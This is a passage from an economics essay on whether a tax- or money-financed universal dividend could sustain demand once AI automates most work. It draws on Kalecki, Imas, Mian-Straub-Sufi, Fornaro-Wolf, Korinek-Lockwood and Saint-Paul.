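Kalecki also considered the effect on new investment. Suppose a project has an expected return of 9 per cent and firms can borrow at 3 per cent. The difference of 6 points is the reward for risk, which an income tax of 15 per cent cuts to 5.1. If the tax rises to 25 per cent, lenders will want 3.4 per cent to keep the same interest after tax, and the firm's reward falls to 4.2. But by Kalecki's equation the dole payments raise gross profits by about 13 per cent, and if firms expect this to last, the return on the project goes from 9 to 10.2 per cent. Subtracting interest and tax leaves 5.1 again. (Kalecki used a rounder figure of 9.9 per cent, which is not quite enough.)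 The tax therefore need not discourage investment if the money returns as sales and firms believe that it will keep doing so, but a firm that doubts the future sales would still cancel the project.

### The balanced-budget multiplier

Kalecki's result is a case of what economists call the balanced-budget multiplier, the change in output when a government raises taxes and spending by the same amount. In the textbook version the government buys goods worth G. The sellers spend a fraction c of their new income, the people who receive that spend a fraction c of it, and so on, which adds up to

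G + cG + c²G + …

The tax has the opposite effect, but it begins one step later, because taxpayers would have spent only cG of the money they lose:

cG + c²G + c³G + …

Subtracting one from the other leaves G, so output rises by exactly the amount of the extra spending. *The Sophistry of the Balanced Budget Multiplier* sets out this series to dispute it.

A dividend is different because the government buys nothing itself. Macmillan's *Multiplier Effects of Changes in Government Transfers and Taxes* compares spending 50 billion dollars on bridges with handing out the same sum, which affects demand only when somebody spends it. The first G therefore drops out of the series, and if taxpayers and recipients spent the same fraction of their income, the remaining terms would cancel. *Super Haavelmo*, which extends the economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1945 work on balanced budgets, gives the general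 condition. A tax-financed expansion raises output when the people taxed spend less of their income than the government and the recipients do.

Geerolf's lecture notes, *Redistributive Policies*, give a numerical example of this for an economy that still has wages. The bottom 90 per cent spend all of an extra dollar, while the top 10 per cent, who earn half of all income, spend a third of an extra dollar. With a 25 per cent income tax, and with firms investing a sixth of any extra output, transferring 1 billion dollars from the top to the bottom raises output by 2 billion. The top group receives half of that increase and keeps 750 million after tax, so it recovers three quarters of what it paid.

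Without wages, owners recover more of the tax, because all the extra sales become profit. If, as before, recipients spend 90 per cent of extra income and owners spend 20 per cent, an extra dollar of dividend first raises spending by 70 cents, and owners then spend a fifth of the resulting profit. If investment does not change, output rises by 0.7/0.8, or about 88 cents, and owners lose about 12 cents on the dollar. If firms also invest a fifth of any extra output, it rises by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17 dollars, and owners gain about 17 cents. Once all the machines are busy, output cannot rise, and owners lose one unit of goods for each extra unit that recipients buy.

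These sums assume that firms respond to new orders by producing more, not by raising prices. In *Redistribution and the Multiplier*, Monacelli and Perotti study government spending paid for by taxes on different groups. When prices are slow to change, output rises more if the tax falls on people who can borrow freely, usually the better-off. When prices adjust at once, who pays the tax either makes no difference or has the opposite effect. CORE Econ's *Unit 5 Macroeconomic policy* warns that no single multiplier applies at all times, so the 88 cents and the 1.17 dollars illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

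### The leak that never closes

Exley also argues that the payments would shrink with each round of spending. The government collects 100 dollars and pays it out, recipients spend it, and a 90 per cent tax brings back 90. Owners keep 10, so the next round is 90 dollars, then 81, then 73. He accepts that profits do not shrink today's economy in this way, because owners reinvest them and the investment creates jobs. With AI, he says, reinvested profit no longer returns as wages, so the money owners keep never gets back to consumers.

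But owners' profits can return to firms as spending without being paid out as wages. An owner who orders a factory from a builder that employs only robots still pays for it, and the builder's takings are taxable profit. If owners spend their 10 dollars on wine or machines, recipients buy goods for 90 dollars and owners for 10, so sales stay at 100 and the next dividend is 90 again. Exley concludes that only a tax of 100 per cent would work, and the formula gives the same answer when recipients spend everything and investment is zero. His argument is therefore sound for an economy in which nobody invests, but he gives no reason why owners with profits to use would stop investing.

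He also says that even taking all corporate profits, 4.3 trillion dollars, would not cover the 6 trillion a year needed to replace the pay of 46 million well-paid Americans. This ignores where the lost wages go. Firms that stop paying them can keep the money, which would raise profits far above 4.3 trillion, or cut prices, which would let a smaller dividend buy the same goods. His point that competition would shrink profits is better, but in a closed economy competition cannot make income disappear. It would move some of that income to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as land, energy and chips, and a tax on the profits of AI companies alone would miss it.

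### Printing the money

A government could also leave profits untaxed and pay the dividend with newly created money, which seems to be what Musk has in mind. Owners would then have more to spend than under a tax, so a smaller dividend would be enough for all output to be sold. The dividend would have to equal (1 − b − i)/a of output. With investment at a fifth of output, that is 67 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for a dividend paid from tax.

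A printed dividend of this size only replaces spending that owners hold back, so it need not push prices up. Kalecki argued in 1943 that government spending financed by borrowing would likewise cause no inflation as long as it stopped at the full use of resources. If 10 dollars are printed each round to offset the leak in Exley's example, total spending stays at 100 dollars as long as owners leave their own 10 dollars unspent, although Exley predicts accelerating inflation. In the economy that invests 80 per cent of its output, however, spending already matches capacity, so any printed dividend would be inflationary.

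The money that owners hold back accumulates. In the example with investment at a fifth, they receive 100 a year, consume 20, spend 20 on new machines and add 60 to their holdings of money. After ten years without growth, these holdings would be worth six years of output. Owners could spend them on land or compute at any time, and demand would then far exceed what the economy could produce. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* argues that the government will most likely have to discourage spending by wealthier people at some point, and that a well-targeted tax is the best way to do it. Printing the money may therefore only postpone the tax.

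Fast growth would help, as Musk expects. If output grew by 30 per cent a year, owners' holdings would level off at about 2.6 years of output instead of rising without limit. That is still a great deal of unspent money, and growth would be uneven. Some economists cited in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) expect energy demand and supply-chain bottlenecks to cause inflation in the near term, even if AI makes other things cheaper. A dividend could therefore create demand that robot factories had the capacity to meet but the power stations supplying them did not.

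## Models of spending: how automation could leave output unsold

The dividend formula takes investment as given, but investment depends partly on interest rates, which depend partly on how much people want to save. When automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save most of it, owners have more money to lend. Interest rates should then fall, and firms should borrow for projects that were unprofitable before. A robot that returns 3 per cent a year loses money for a firm that borrows at 5 per cent but makes money for one that borrows at 1 per cent. The owners' extra saving could therefore fund enough orders for machines that firms would still sell everything they could produce.

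The natural rate of interest is the real rate (the rate after inflation) at which planned saving equals planned investment while the economy produces at potential. The more owners want to save, the lower the natural rate, but the actual rate may not fall as far. Lenders can always hold cash, which pays no interest, so a central bank cannot cut its rate much below zero. This limit, the zero lower bound, applies to interest before inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, a loan at zero interest has a real rate of about −2 per cent, so moderate inflation gives the central bank room to cut the real rate below zero. If the natural rate is even lower than that, excess saving reduces output, a situation called a liquidity trap.

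### An island of fish and coconuts

Imas noticed that forecasts of AI-driven growth were all positive, and that the papers behind them did not consider a collapse in demand. To see whether demand could collapse, he began with a story the economist Tom Cunningham suggested. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders and spend their whole wage on food. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

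Somebody then invents nets that fish by themselves. The fishers move to the coconut groves, fish become cheap, and the workers may be better off. Later, coconut-picking machines replace every worker. Nobody earns a wage, so the only customers are the 10 owners, who together want 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

Lower interest rates would not help, because nobody would borrow at any rate to build another net while existing nets were idle. A dividend would help a great deal, since the owners could give each worker 98 items a day and still eat their fill. But the owners already have all the food they want, so in this story they have no selfish reason to pay a dividend.

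The story depends on satiation, the point at which people would not buy more of a good however cheap it became. Imas borrows an example from the economist Luis Garicano. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. People did not use 40,000 times as much light, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy. One reader of the essay replied that use per person had still risen about 13,000-fold. People also spent what they saved on lighting on other things. Even if people can have enough light, it is much harder to believe that they can have enough of everything, including products that do not exist yet.

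### From 100 to 52

Imas's numerical model needs a weaker assumption. Owners can always want more, as long as they spend a smaller part of their income than workers do. Output, Y, equals total spending. Part of that is baseline consumption, A, which does not depend on current income. The rest is a fraction m of income:

Y = A + mY, so Y = A/(1 − m)

The fraction m is the average of the marginal propensities to consume of workers (0.9) and owners (0.2), weighted by their shares of income. Before AI, the labour share is 0.60, so m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. With baseline consumption at 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100.

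AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05 and prices by 30 per cent. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption only to 40, because Imas assumes that people are close to satiated. The fraction m drops to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235. Output therefore falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, slightly more than half its earlier level, even though the economy could produce more than before.

The result is not very sensitive to the share of income that owners spend. If they spent half instead of a fifth, output would fall to 57, assuming baseline consumption was again set to make initial output 100 and then rose by the same proportion. Baseline consumption matters much more. If cheaper goods raised it from 38 to 80, output would stay at 100 even with no wages. If it rose only to 40, any labour share below 57 per cent would reduce output. Nobody has a good estimate of how far cheaper goods would raise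 baseline consumption in an economy with advanced AI.

### Adding a dividend

Imas does not work out how large a dividend would bring output back to 100, but his numbers are enough to do so. The calculation here extends his example and is not part of his essay. Suppose that a tax takes a fraction x of the owners' income and the government pays it to people who spend 0.9 of it. Each unit moved raises spending by 0.7, so

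m = 0.235 + 0.95 × 0.7 × x

To return output to 100 with baseline consumption at 40, m must rise to 0.6. This requires x to be about 0.55, so the government would have to transfer 55 per cent of the owners' income, or 52 units. The owners would keep 43 units after tax, compared with 50 in the slump. They would be only about 7 units worse off after paying 52 in tax, because higher sales would raise their pre-tax income by about 45.

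An output of 100 only matches the level before AI, and the machines could presumably make more. The required tax rises quickly with the output target.

| Output to be sold | Part of owners' income taxed |
|---|---|
| 52 | 0% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 150 | 75% |
| 200 | 85% |
| 400 | 100% |

No dividend could raise output above 400, because recipients save a tenth of what they get and firms in this version invest nothing. If firms did invest, all the tax rates would be lower, as in the national-accounts formula.

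Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to every citizen, because he expects taxes on profits to discourage investment. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, since someone who sold in an emergency would then have neither wages nor capital income. In his model, the source of the payment does not affect demand as long as the income goes to people who spend most of it.

### Would investment fill the gap?

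In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects to treating owners' income as if it left the economy. He is responding to an essay by Citrini in which consumer spending collapses after the labour share falls from 56 to 46 per cent. Albrecht argues that owners' savings finance investment. The largest cloud-computing companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so he does not see how consumption can collapse for lack of demand while investment booms.

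Imas accepts that ignoring investment is a strong assumption, and he includes investment in a second version of the model. The economy has 300 units of capital and produces 100, of which 15 go to investment. That leaves baseline consumption at 23. He thinks it unrealistic to expect investment after AI to rise to the 50 per cent or more of output needed to prevent a slump, unless there are many more profitable projects. In the model it stays near 15 per cent, and output falls to 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37. The slump is deeper than in the version without investment because firms order fewer machines as their sales fall.

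Whether firms can sell all their output depends largely on the growth they expect. If a twentieth of capital wears out each year, 15 units of investment are just enough to maintain a stock of 300. An economy growing by 13 per cent a year would need another 39 units to expand its capital at the same rate. Total investment would then be 54, about what households would leave unspent at an output of 100. Firms that expected such growth would therefore invest enough for everything to be sold, at least at first. If they expected stagnation, they would invest too little and so bring it about. Rich countries have grown by 13 per cent only in exceptional years and have never sustained it, though Musk has predicted double-digit growth.

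For now, investment is booming. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that America's largest technology firms spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2025 than they earned from operations, for the first time. In *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues describe a large investment surge that firms increasingly finance with debt. This supports Albrecht's view of the present, but it is weaker evidence about a time when firms have built most of the data centres they want.

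Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. He expects the transition to be gradual, with people keeping work that requires physical presence, trust or legal responsibility. Like Trammell, he expects people to keep finding new things to want, and AI might supply some of them, such as life extension. Firms that foresaw such products would have reason to invest. He also expects governments to respond to falling demand with more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a wealth fund before output falls. But he expects weak demand to keep growth below the more optimistic forecasts.

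The appeal to government action is awkward as an argument against a dividend, since a dividend is one of the responses he has in mind. His point about new products is better because it doesn't depend on policy. He also discusses *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell and colleagues, in which output falls by a different mechanism, as lower wages reduce saving and the capital stock shrinks.

### Saving by the rich

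The American labour share has fallen by more than ten percentage points since 1960, while output has grown several times over. If income moved from spenders to savers, something must have replaced the lost spending. The economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi argue that the rich lent their savings to everyone else, who spent the money. Both Imas and later models draw on this argument.

Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, use tax records from 1963 to 2019 to trace household saving through banks and funds to the final borrower. According to slides presenting the same work, annual saving by the top 1 per cent has risen since the early 1980s by an amount equal to 3 to 4 per cent of national income. Investment did not rise. About half of the financial assets the rich accumulated were claims on household and government debt. Their saving financed much of the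 growth in middle-class borrowing before 2008 and in federal debt afterwards.

*Indebted Demand* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021) explains why the rich save more of their income. It assumes that people value both consuming and leaving wealth to their heirs, and that as they get richer, their desire to consume more fades faster than their desire to leave more. A rich household therefore saves most of a permanent rise in income. The evidence the paper cites supports this. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes found that the richest American households saved about 51 cents of each dollar of lifetime income, compared with 13 cents for those in the middle. An estimate based on work by Fisher and others has the top 1 per cent saving about 65 per cent of after-tax income between 2004 and 2016, while the other 99 per cent as a group spent slightly more than they earned. On these estimates, the rich would spend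 between 35 and 49 cents of each dollar, more than the 20 cents in Imas's example.

When more income goes to the rich, the natural rate falls until other people are willing to borrow what the rich want to save. The loans sustain demand for a while, but the interest on them moves still more income to the savers, and the natural rate has to fall again. Mian, Straub and Sufi call this indebted demand. By their rough calculation, a 10 per cent rise in the wealth of the richest households lowers the interest rate by 0.2 percentage points. Their paper *What Explains the Decline in r\*?* compares households born in the same years and concludes that rising inequality lowered the natural rate more than the ageing of the baby boomers did.

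Borrowing cannot make up for missing spending forever. In *Extreme inequality is fueling a global debt crisis* (2026), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, Mian describes how American households stopped adding to their debts in 2008. The Federal Reserve cut its rate to zero, but that was not enough, and government deficits replaced household borrowing. He recalls the advice of Marriner Eccles, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, who told the Senate in 1933 to take some of the surplus of the rich "to enable consumers to consume and business to operate at a profit". Mian does not know why investment failed to rise when interest rates were so low. He suggests that finance may be badly suited to long-term projects, or that regulation and other limits on supply may have held firms back. If scarce labour was one of those limits, automation could remove it.

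*Indebted Demand* also models a transfer like the dividend, in which the government taxes savers and gives the money to borrowers, who spend all their income. This raises the natural rate permanently, whereas government borrowing raises it for only a few years. After that the government has to tax people to pay interest to the savers, and unless the savers pay all of that tax themselves, the natural rate ends up lower than before. In a liquidity trap, redistribution raises output without changing the savers' consumption or wealth, because higher sales restore all the income that the tax took. Kalecki's result therefore also holds in a model where people plan their saving over a lifetime.

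### Slump or boom

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy with such savers and a central bank. Workers spend their entire wage. Capitalists, the richest tenth of the population, own all the machines and value wealth for its own sake. Machines do a fraction J of all tasks, and their owners receive the same fraction of income. AI raises J from 0.40 to 0.43 and potential output by 10 per cent. Money wages adjust slowly, so when firms need fewer workers, unemployment rises instead of pay falling immediately.

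Suppose first that the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged. By Kalecki's rule, capitalists' income equals what they consume plus what they invest. AI gives them a larger share of income, which would encourage them to consume and invest more, but falling sales cancel the effect exactly. Their income, which is their share J times output Y, therefore stays the same, so if J rises, Y has to fall. A rise in J from 0.40 to 0.43 reduces output by 7 per cent. Workers get a smaller share of this smaller output. Each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores the sales that other firms lose as a result, a problem studied in game theory.

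If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom. Firms order machines to use the new methods, and output grows as the machines arrive. Workers' consumption drops at first, because the labour share falls at once while the productivity gains take time. It later rises above its starting level, because output grows enough to outweigh the smaller share.

This policy causes inflation in the early years, even though the technology makes production cheaper. Machines have taken over some tasks, so firms will employ everyone only if labour becomes cheaper relative to goods. Money wages barely move, so prices must rise. Once firms have built enough machines, productivity catches up and inflation drops slightly below its target. A central bank that allowed no extra inflation would cause unemployment at the start. Fornaro and Wolf find this problem most likely with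 technologies that displace many workers but raise productivity only a little.

The natural rate rises during the investment boom but later falls below its original level, because workers receive a smaller share of income and buy less than they otherwise would. In the basic version, the interest rate starts at 5.5 per cent and the natural rate stays well above zero. But the 5.5 per cent is the return on machines, and savers accept less on bonds, which are easier to sell. When Fornaro and Wolf set the bond rate 5 points lower, at 0.5 per cent, the natural rate falls below zero and the central bank cannot lower its rate to match. Output stays below potential, and firms stop investing in machines that would have raised it. The trap therefore depends on interest rates being low before AI arrives, and on a lower limit of zero for the real rate, which is stricter than the limit facing a central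 bank that allows 2 per cent inflation.

American interest rates may be low enough for this to matter. In *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Sophia Cho and John Williams of the New York Fed estimate that the natural rate fell from 2.5–4 per cent in 1970–2000 to about 1 per cent recently, while the labour share also fell. Fornaro and Wolf present this as consistent with their model, but the evidence could also support the opposite explanation. Cho and Williams warn that other forces may have moved both, and in their equation the labour share follows the natural rate. They expect faster growth may raise the two together. If AI speeds up growth for long enough, the natural rate may rise and the trap may never occur. Fornaro and Wolf also stress that they are not predicting a slump, and that a mix of monetary and fiscal policy, including employment subsidies, could prevent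 one.

### When there are no workers left

Fornaro and Wolf model a rise of 3 percentage points in the owners' share of income. In the postlabour limit that share would rise by 60 points, and some of their conclusions would no longer hold. There would be no unemployment that better policy could reverse, and no early inflation caused by wages that do not fall. Workers would not share in a boom, however well the central bank managed it, because their share of income would be zero.

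Full automation also makes a slump less certain. In their model, workers can be idle but machines never are, because the price of hiring a machine falls until somebody uses it. If machines did every task, output would equal the number of machines times what each can make, and could never fall short of potential. For machines to stand idle, some other price, such as that of goods or machine time, has to adjust slowly. Imas builds this in by assuming that firms produce only what customers order. That extra assumption is plausible for an economy with long contracts and posted prices. Falling prices would not help people with no income, who cannot buy anything at a price above zero.

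The fall in the natural rate may not survive full automation either. Fornaro and Wolf do not extend their numbers that far, but on those numbers a machine would produce goods worth 24 per cent of its value each year and lose 15 per cent to wear, a return of 9 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent at the start. The return would not fall as owners bought more machines, because no scarce workers would be needed to run them. The later trap is therefore a danger of partial automation, when machines still need people and people have lost part of their income. At full automation, extra saving would always have a physical use. But the return would come as goods, and would be worth having only if owners wanted the goods, wanted to build more machines with them, or could sell them, and none of these was true of the islanders with their 10 fish.

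Removing wages entirely barely changes the results of Imas's example. Output falls to 50 instead of 52, and bringing it back to 100 would require transferring 57 per cent of the owners' income to recipients instead of 55. The case for redistribution in a slump therefore holds even without workers, provided firms leave machines idle when orders fall.

Private borrowing supported American demand before 2008, but this would be much harder to repeat because few lenders would offer a mortgage to someone with no wage. People living on the dividend could borrow only against future payments, which parliament might cut. The government could still borrow from the owners to pay the dividend. In *Indebted Demand*, such borrowing eventually weakens demand because people who spend most of their income help pay the interest. Without wages, nearly all the tax would have to come from the owners, so their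 taxes would fund the interest they received. Mian and colleagues find that government debt has no lasting effect on interest rates in that case.

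## Who buys the output: owners, machines and dividend recipients

Sustaining demand requires a dividend only if the other possible buyers, the firms that run the machines and the people who own them, would not buy all the output.

Korinek and Juelfs consider it a fallacy that an economy needs wage-earning customers, and cite Martin Ford as someone who holds this view. They agree that all output must have a buyer, but the buyer need not be a person, and people can pay with income from capital, land or benefits. An economy could even thrive if it used all its output for investment, with machines making inputs for other machines. It would have to change what it produces, for example by replacing farms with server farms, but they see no economic law that would prevent this.

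### Machines as the only customers

A mine run by robots could sell copper to a cable factory, which sells cables to a data centre, which designs better robots for the mine. Every sale is between firms. On Fornaro and Wolf's numbers, fully automated machines produce goods worth 24 per cent of their value each year and lose 15 per cent to wear. If firms turned the remaining 9 per cent into extra machines, the economy would double in eight years. Firms would sell all their output to each other, leaving none for people.

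In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood expect people to remain the main consumers for some time after machines take over the work, but AI systems might later absorb a growing share of resources. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), gives the examples of data centres and power plants, and imagines AI systems that run companies and reinvest most of the surplus. A few owners who already consume nearly all they want might choose to reinvest in this way, or AI systems might accumulate resources to pursue their own goals. Korinek and Lockwood present this as a hypothetical case for testing the tax system.

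In their model, an AI system owns all the machines. Suppose that 100 units of machines become 125 over a year, counting the old machines that survive. The AI system uses 5 units for purposes that do nothing for people. The government takes 4 per cent of the remaining 120, which is the best rate in their simplest case, and people consume those 4.8 units. The other 115.2 are next year's machines. Without the tax, all 120 would become machines. Nothing goes unsold either way, so the tax affects what people receive and how fast the economy grows, but not whether firms find buyers. (A profit tax that deducts investment at once would collect nothing from a firm that reinvests everything, so this dividend would need a different tax.)

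The weak point is why anyone would order the machines. A firm buys a machine because it expects to sell what the machine will make. Albrecht quotes Steinberg, another critic of the Citrini essay, who observes that investing in AI makes sense only if somebody has the income to buy what it produces. Firms that sell to one another can meet this condition for a long time, but only while somebody wants the growing stock of machines. Korinek and Lockwood give their AI system a goal, so its machines always have a use. Human owners might want more machines to consume more later, to hold wealth for its own sake, or to carry out a large project such as settling Mars.

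If the owners decided they had enough machines, sales could fall towards zero. Suppose they have 100 machines, which make 24 new ones a year. Once the owners stop expanding, orders drop to the 15 needed to replace worn-out machines. Making 15 takes only about 63 machines, so the rest stand idle, and the owners don't replace those when they wear out. Annual replacement then falls to about 9, which takes only 39 machines to make, and the decline continues because the machines' only use is to make more machines.

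If households kept buying 6 units a year, output would stop falling at 16 instead of reaching zero, because the economy would still need about 67 machines to make those goods and replace machines that wear out. To pay for the 6 units out of tax, the government would have to raise the rate from 25 per cent of output to 37.5 per cent as output fell, or else borrow. A dividend therefore has some use even in an economy whose firms can buy all its output, because it would limit the fall in output if those firms stopped expanding.

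### How much owners would have to buy

Owners could also use their profits to buy consumer goods. *The AI Layoff Trap* derives how much of their gains they would have to spend to make up for the lost spending of the workers they replace. Suppose a worker earned 50,000 dollars and spent 45,000. If AI does the job for 20,000, the owner gains 30,000 and cannot replace the lost sales even by spending all of it. If the AI costs 5,000, the owner gains 45,000 and would have to spend all of it. If the AI costs nothing, the owner would have to spend 90 per cent of the gain, the same share that the worker spent of their wage.

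That is far more than rich households usually spend out of extra income. But the calculation covers a single sector and treats the cost of the AI as money that leaves the sector. Across the whole economy, that money goes to the owners of chip factories and power stations, who can also spend it, so owners might need to spend a smaller part of each firm's gain than the calculation implies. As a group, though, they would still have to spend or invest as much as the workers had spent.

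### Luxury goods in place of mass production

Even if owners spent enough to sustain demand, they would not buy what workers buy. Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy in which this difference matters. People buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by a traditional method. Each good also has a mass-production method controlled by a single owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch. This method uses less labour per unit but needs a fixed staff of skilled workers, so it is worthwhile only for goods that many people can afford.

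AI then replaces the skilled staff. Their wage falls to zero, and the middle class that bought the goods further up the order disappears. Everyone except the owners now lives on the same unskilled wage, plus a dividend if the government funds one by taxing profits.

To illustrate the dividend's effect, suppose the wage is 120, or 1 per unit of labour, and each good takes 10 units of labour by the traditional method and 4 by mass production. Competition from the traditional method holds the price of every good at 10, so a mass producer makes a profit of 6 on each customer.

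| Profit tax | Dividend | Goods each person buys | Profit per customer after tax, for each producer | Total profit per customer after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| 33% | 30 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 67% | 80 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 83% | 120 | 24 | 1 | 24 |

The dividend grows faster than the tax rate because of what Saint-Paul calls a multiplier. A 67 per cent tax on the original profits of 72 would raise only 48. But people spend that money on goods they could not afford before. The makers of those goods start to earn profits, which the government also taxes, and the dividend rises to 80.

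With or without the dividend, nobody in this economy is idle and nothing goes unsold. Owners spend their profits on a huge variety of goods, in quantities too small for mass production. Each worker supplies 120 units of labour. Without the dividend, 48 units make the 12 mass-produced goods and the other 72 make about 7 luxuries by the traditional method. With the dividend, funded by the 67 per cent tax, 80 units make 20 mass-produced goods and 40 make 4 luxuries. Total output rises from about 19 goods to 24 because the dividend makes markets larger, so more of the work uses the efficient method.

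### Which owners would support a dividend

The maker of the twelfth good sells to everybody even without a dividend, so a tax only costs him money. The maker of the twentieth has no customers until the tax reaches 67 per cent, and wants it at exactly that rate. In Saint-Paul's terms the twelfth good is a necessity and the twentieth a luxury, though his luxuries are more like dishwashers than yachts. Producers of luxuries therefore want a population that can afford more than the basics, while producers of necessities are content with automation and little redistribution.

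The outcome depends on how owners influence policy. If a single owner who makes a luxury good can set policy, he chooses AI together with a dividend just large enough for people to afford his product. If the government cannot collect enough tax to fund that dividend, he prefers to block AI and keep the skilled workers, who are also his customers. Saint-Paul calls this policy Post-Fordism. He notes that it may be harder to evade than a profit tax, since a firm can dodge the tax but has to pay the workers it needs for production.

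If owners compete by offering money to politicians, the dividend disappears. Raising the tax from zero to 67 per cent costs the 12 makers of necessities 4 per customer each, or 48 in all, and gives the 8 makers of luxuries 2 each, or 16 in all. The makers of necessities can therefore always outbid the others, and Saint-Paul proves that the resulting tax is zero. If makers of necessities expect public pressure to force through a large dividend once AI arrives, they would rather block AI, while makers of luxuries become more willing to accept it. The result can change if owners value staying in business for its own sake, because makers of luxuries then have more to lose and will bid more to keep the skilled jobs.

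This weakens the argument, made by Ford and Reich, that business leaders will come to support a basic income because they need customers. In Kalecki's model, owners recover the tax they pay because idle machines start working again, but in Saint-Paul's, owners as a group lose money on every dividend, even though it raises output. Many large investors own a small part of every company, so they would care about total profit, which is highest with no tax. Owners' self-interest could produce a dividend in a deep slump, or where makers of luxuries dominate politics, but in ordinary times recipients would have to win it with votes.

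The model does not cover a fully post-labour economy, because everyone in it still earns a wage for unskilled work. In Saint-Paul's formula the dividend is proportional to that wage. If the wage were zero, nobody could buy the first good, so no producer would earn a profit for the government to tax. The government would need another way to fund the dividend, such as newly created money or a tax on what owners earn by selling to one another.

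### Land and energy

So far, the price of what recipients buy has not risen. Imas points out that even if labour cost nothing, firms would still need energy, land and raw materials, so prices would stay above zero. Korinek and Lockwood list other things that nobody can reproduce, including radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and certain datasets. If AI firms want the same scarce things as households, they will bid up their prices.

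Someone who receives a dividend of 1,000 dollars a month might spend 500 on manufactured goods and digital services and 500 on housing, food and energy. If AI cut the cost of manufactured goods and digital services by 80 per cent, to 100 dollars, but housing, food and energy doubled in price, the same purchases would cost 1,100 dollars, more than the dividend. After that cut, the recipient would be worse off if housing, food and energy rose by more than 80 per cent. Even if manufactured goods and digital services became free, a doubling in the price of the rest would cancel the gain. Without wages, the dividend would have to cover the whole cost of subsistence, which depends heavily on land and energy.

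A constant dividend would buy less land as the AI economy grew. Suppose a region has 100 hectares. Households receive 100 in dividends and spend half of it on land. Data-centre firms also bid 50, so each group gets 50 hectares. If the firms then raise their bid to 450, the price rises fivefold and households keep only 10 hectares. To keep 50 hectares, households would also have to bid 450, which would take a dividend nine times as large. A dividend set as a share of output could keep pace with the firms' bids, but one indexed only to the price of manufactured goods would not.

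The higher land price is also income for landowners. If the government took 80 per cent of land rents and added them to the dividend, households in this example would receive about 767 and could afford 46 hectares, assuming that the data centres still bid 450. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes of this kind because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. They warn that the supply of some things only looks fixed. A heavy tax on known rare-earth deposits could discourage companies from searching for more, and a tax on power stations would discourage building them.

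Scarcity also weakens the effect of a dividend on sales. With the spending rates used so far, moving a dollar from owners to recipients raises spending on goods by 70 cents. But if half of the recipients' 90 cents goes to landlords, who spend a fifth of their income as other owners do, spending on goods is 54 cents and the gain is only 34. If machines stand idle because there is too little electricity, extra spending can only raise the price of electricity until somebody builds more power stations.

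### Robots Are Us

If owners do invest everything they save, the worry is instead that a dividend would raise consumption at the expense of new machines and so lower future output. This concern comes from the model in *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell and colleagues. The paper was partly inspired by Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, in which robots do almost all the work and growth stalls because the government does not reinvest.

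As Imas summarises it, the model has two goods. Corn stands for mass-produced goods, which machines and computer code can make. Prayers stand for services that only people can provide, such as therapy or spiritual guidance. People work and save when young, and live off their savings when old. Young people's savings pay for the next generation's machines.

Now suppose that each generation at first has to write all its code from scratch, but later 70 per cent of the old code remains usable, so programmers have to replace only 30 per cent to keep the stock constant. Programmers' wages initially rise because their work is worth more, so they save more and the economy builds more machines. But the old code accumulates and competes with programmers, who move into the service sector and push down wages there too. Young people on lower wages save less, which leaves fewer machines for the next generation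 and lowers wages again.

In a simulation where people save little, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point. The stock of machines shrinks by 65 per cent, wages fall by 25 per cent, and welfare falls by 16.5 per cent in the long run. With a much higher saving rate, welfare rises permanently in the same simulation. The decline therefore depends on low saving, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would occur in an economy with advanced AI.

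The model reverses the usual pattern of who saves. Its workers do all the saving, and its owners are retired people who spend everything they have. In American data on lifetime income, the rich save a far larger share of their income than everyone else, so a shift of income from workers to owners should raise saving. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* identifies breakaway as the point at which saving from machine and AI income alone covers the investment needed to continue automating, making workers' saving unnecessary. Before that point, automating too quickly can undermine itself by cutting the wages that help to finance it.

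The other is that the harm comes mainly from technologies that raise productivity only a little. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that in some versions of their model small improvements leave later generations worse off while large ones make them better off. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, likewise find that when barely productive machines take over junior jobs, fewer people train for careers that need experience, and output falls in the long run. Sufficiently productive automation raises both output and welfare. AI that could replace nearly all labour would surely count as a large improvement, and it would not need experienced workers.

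### How a dividend can slow growth

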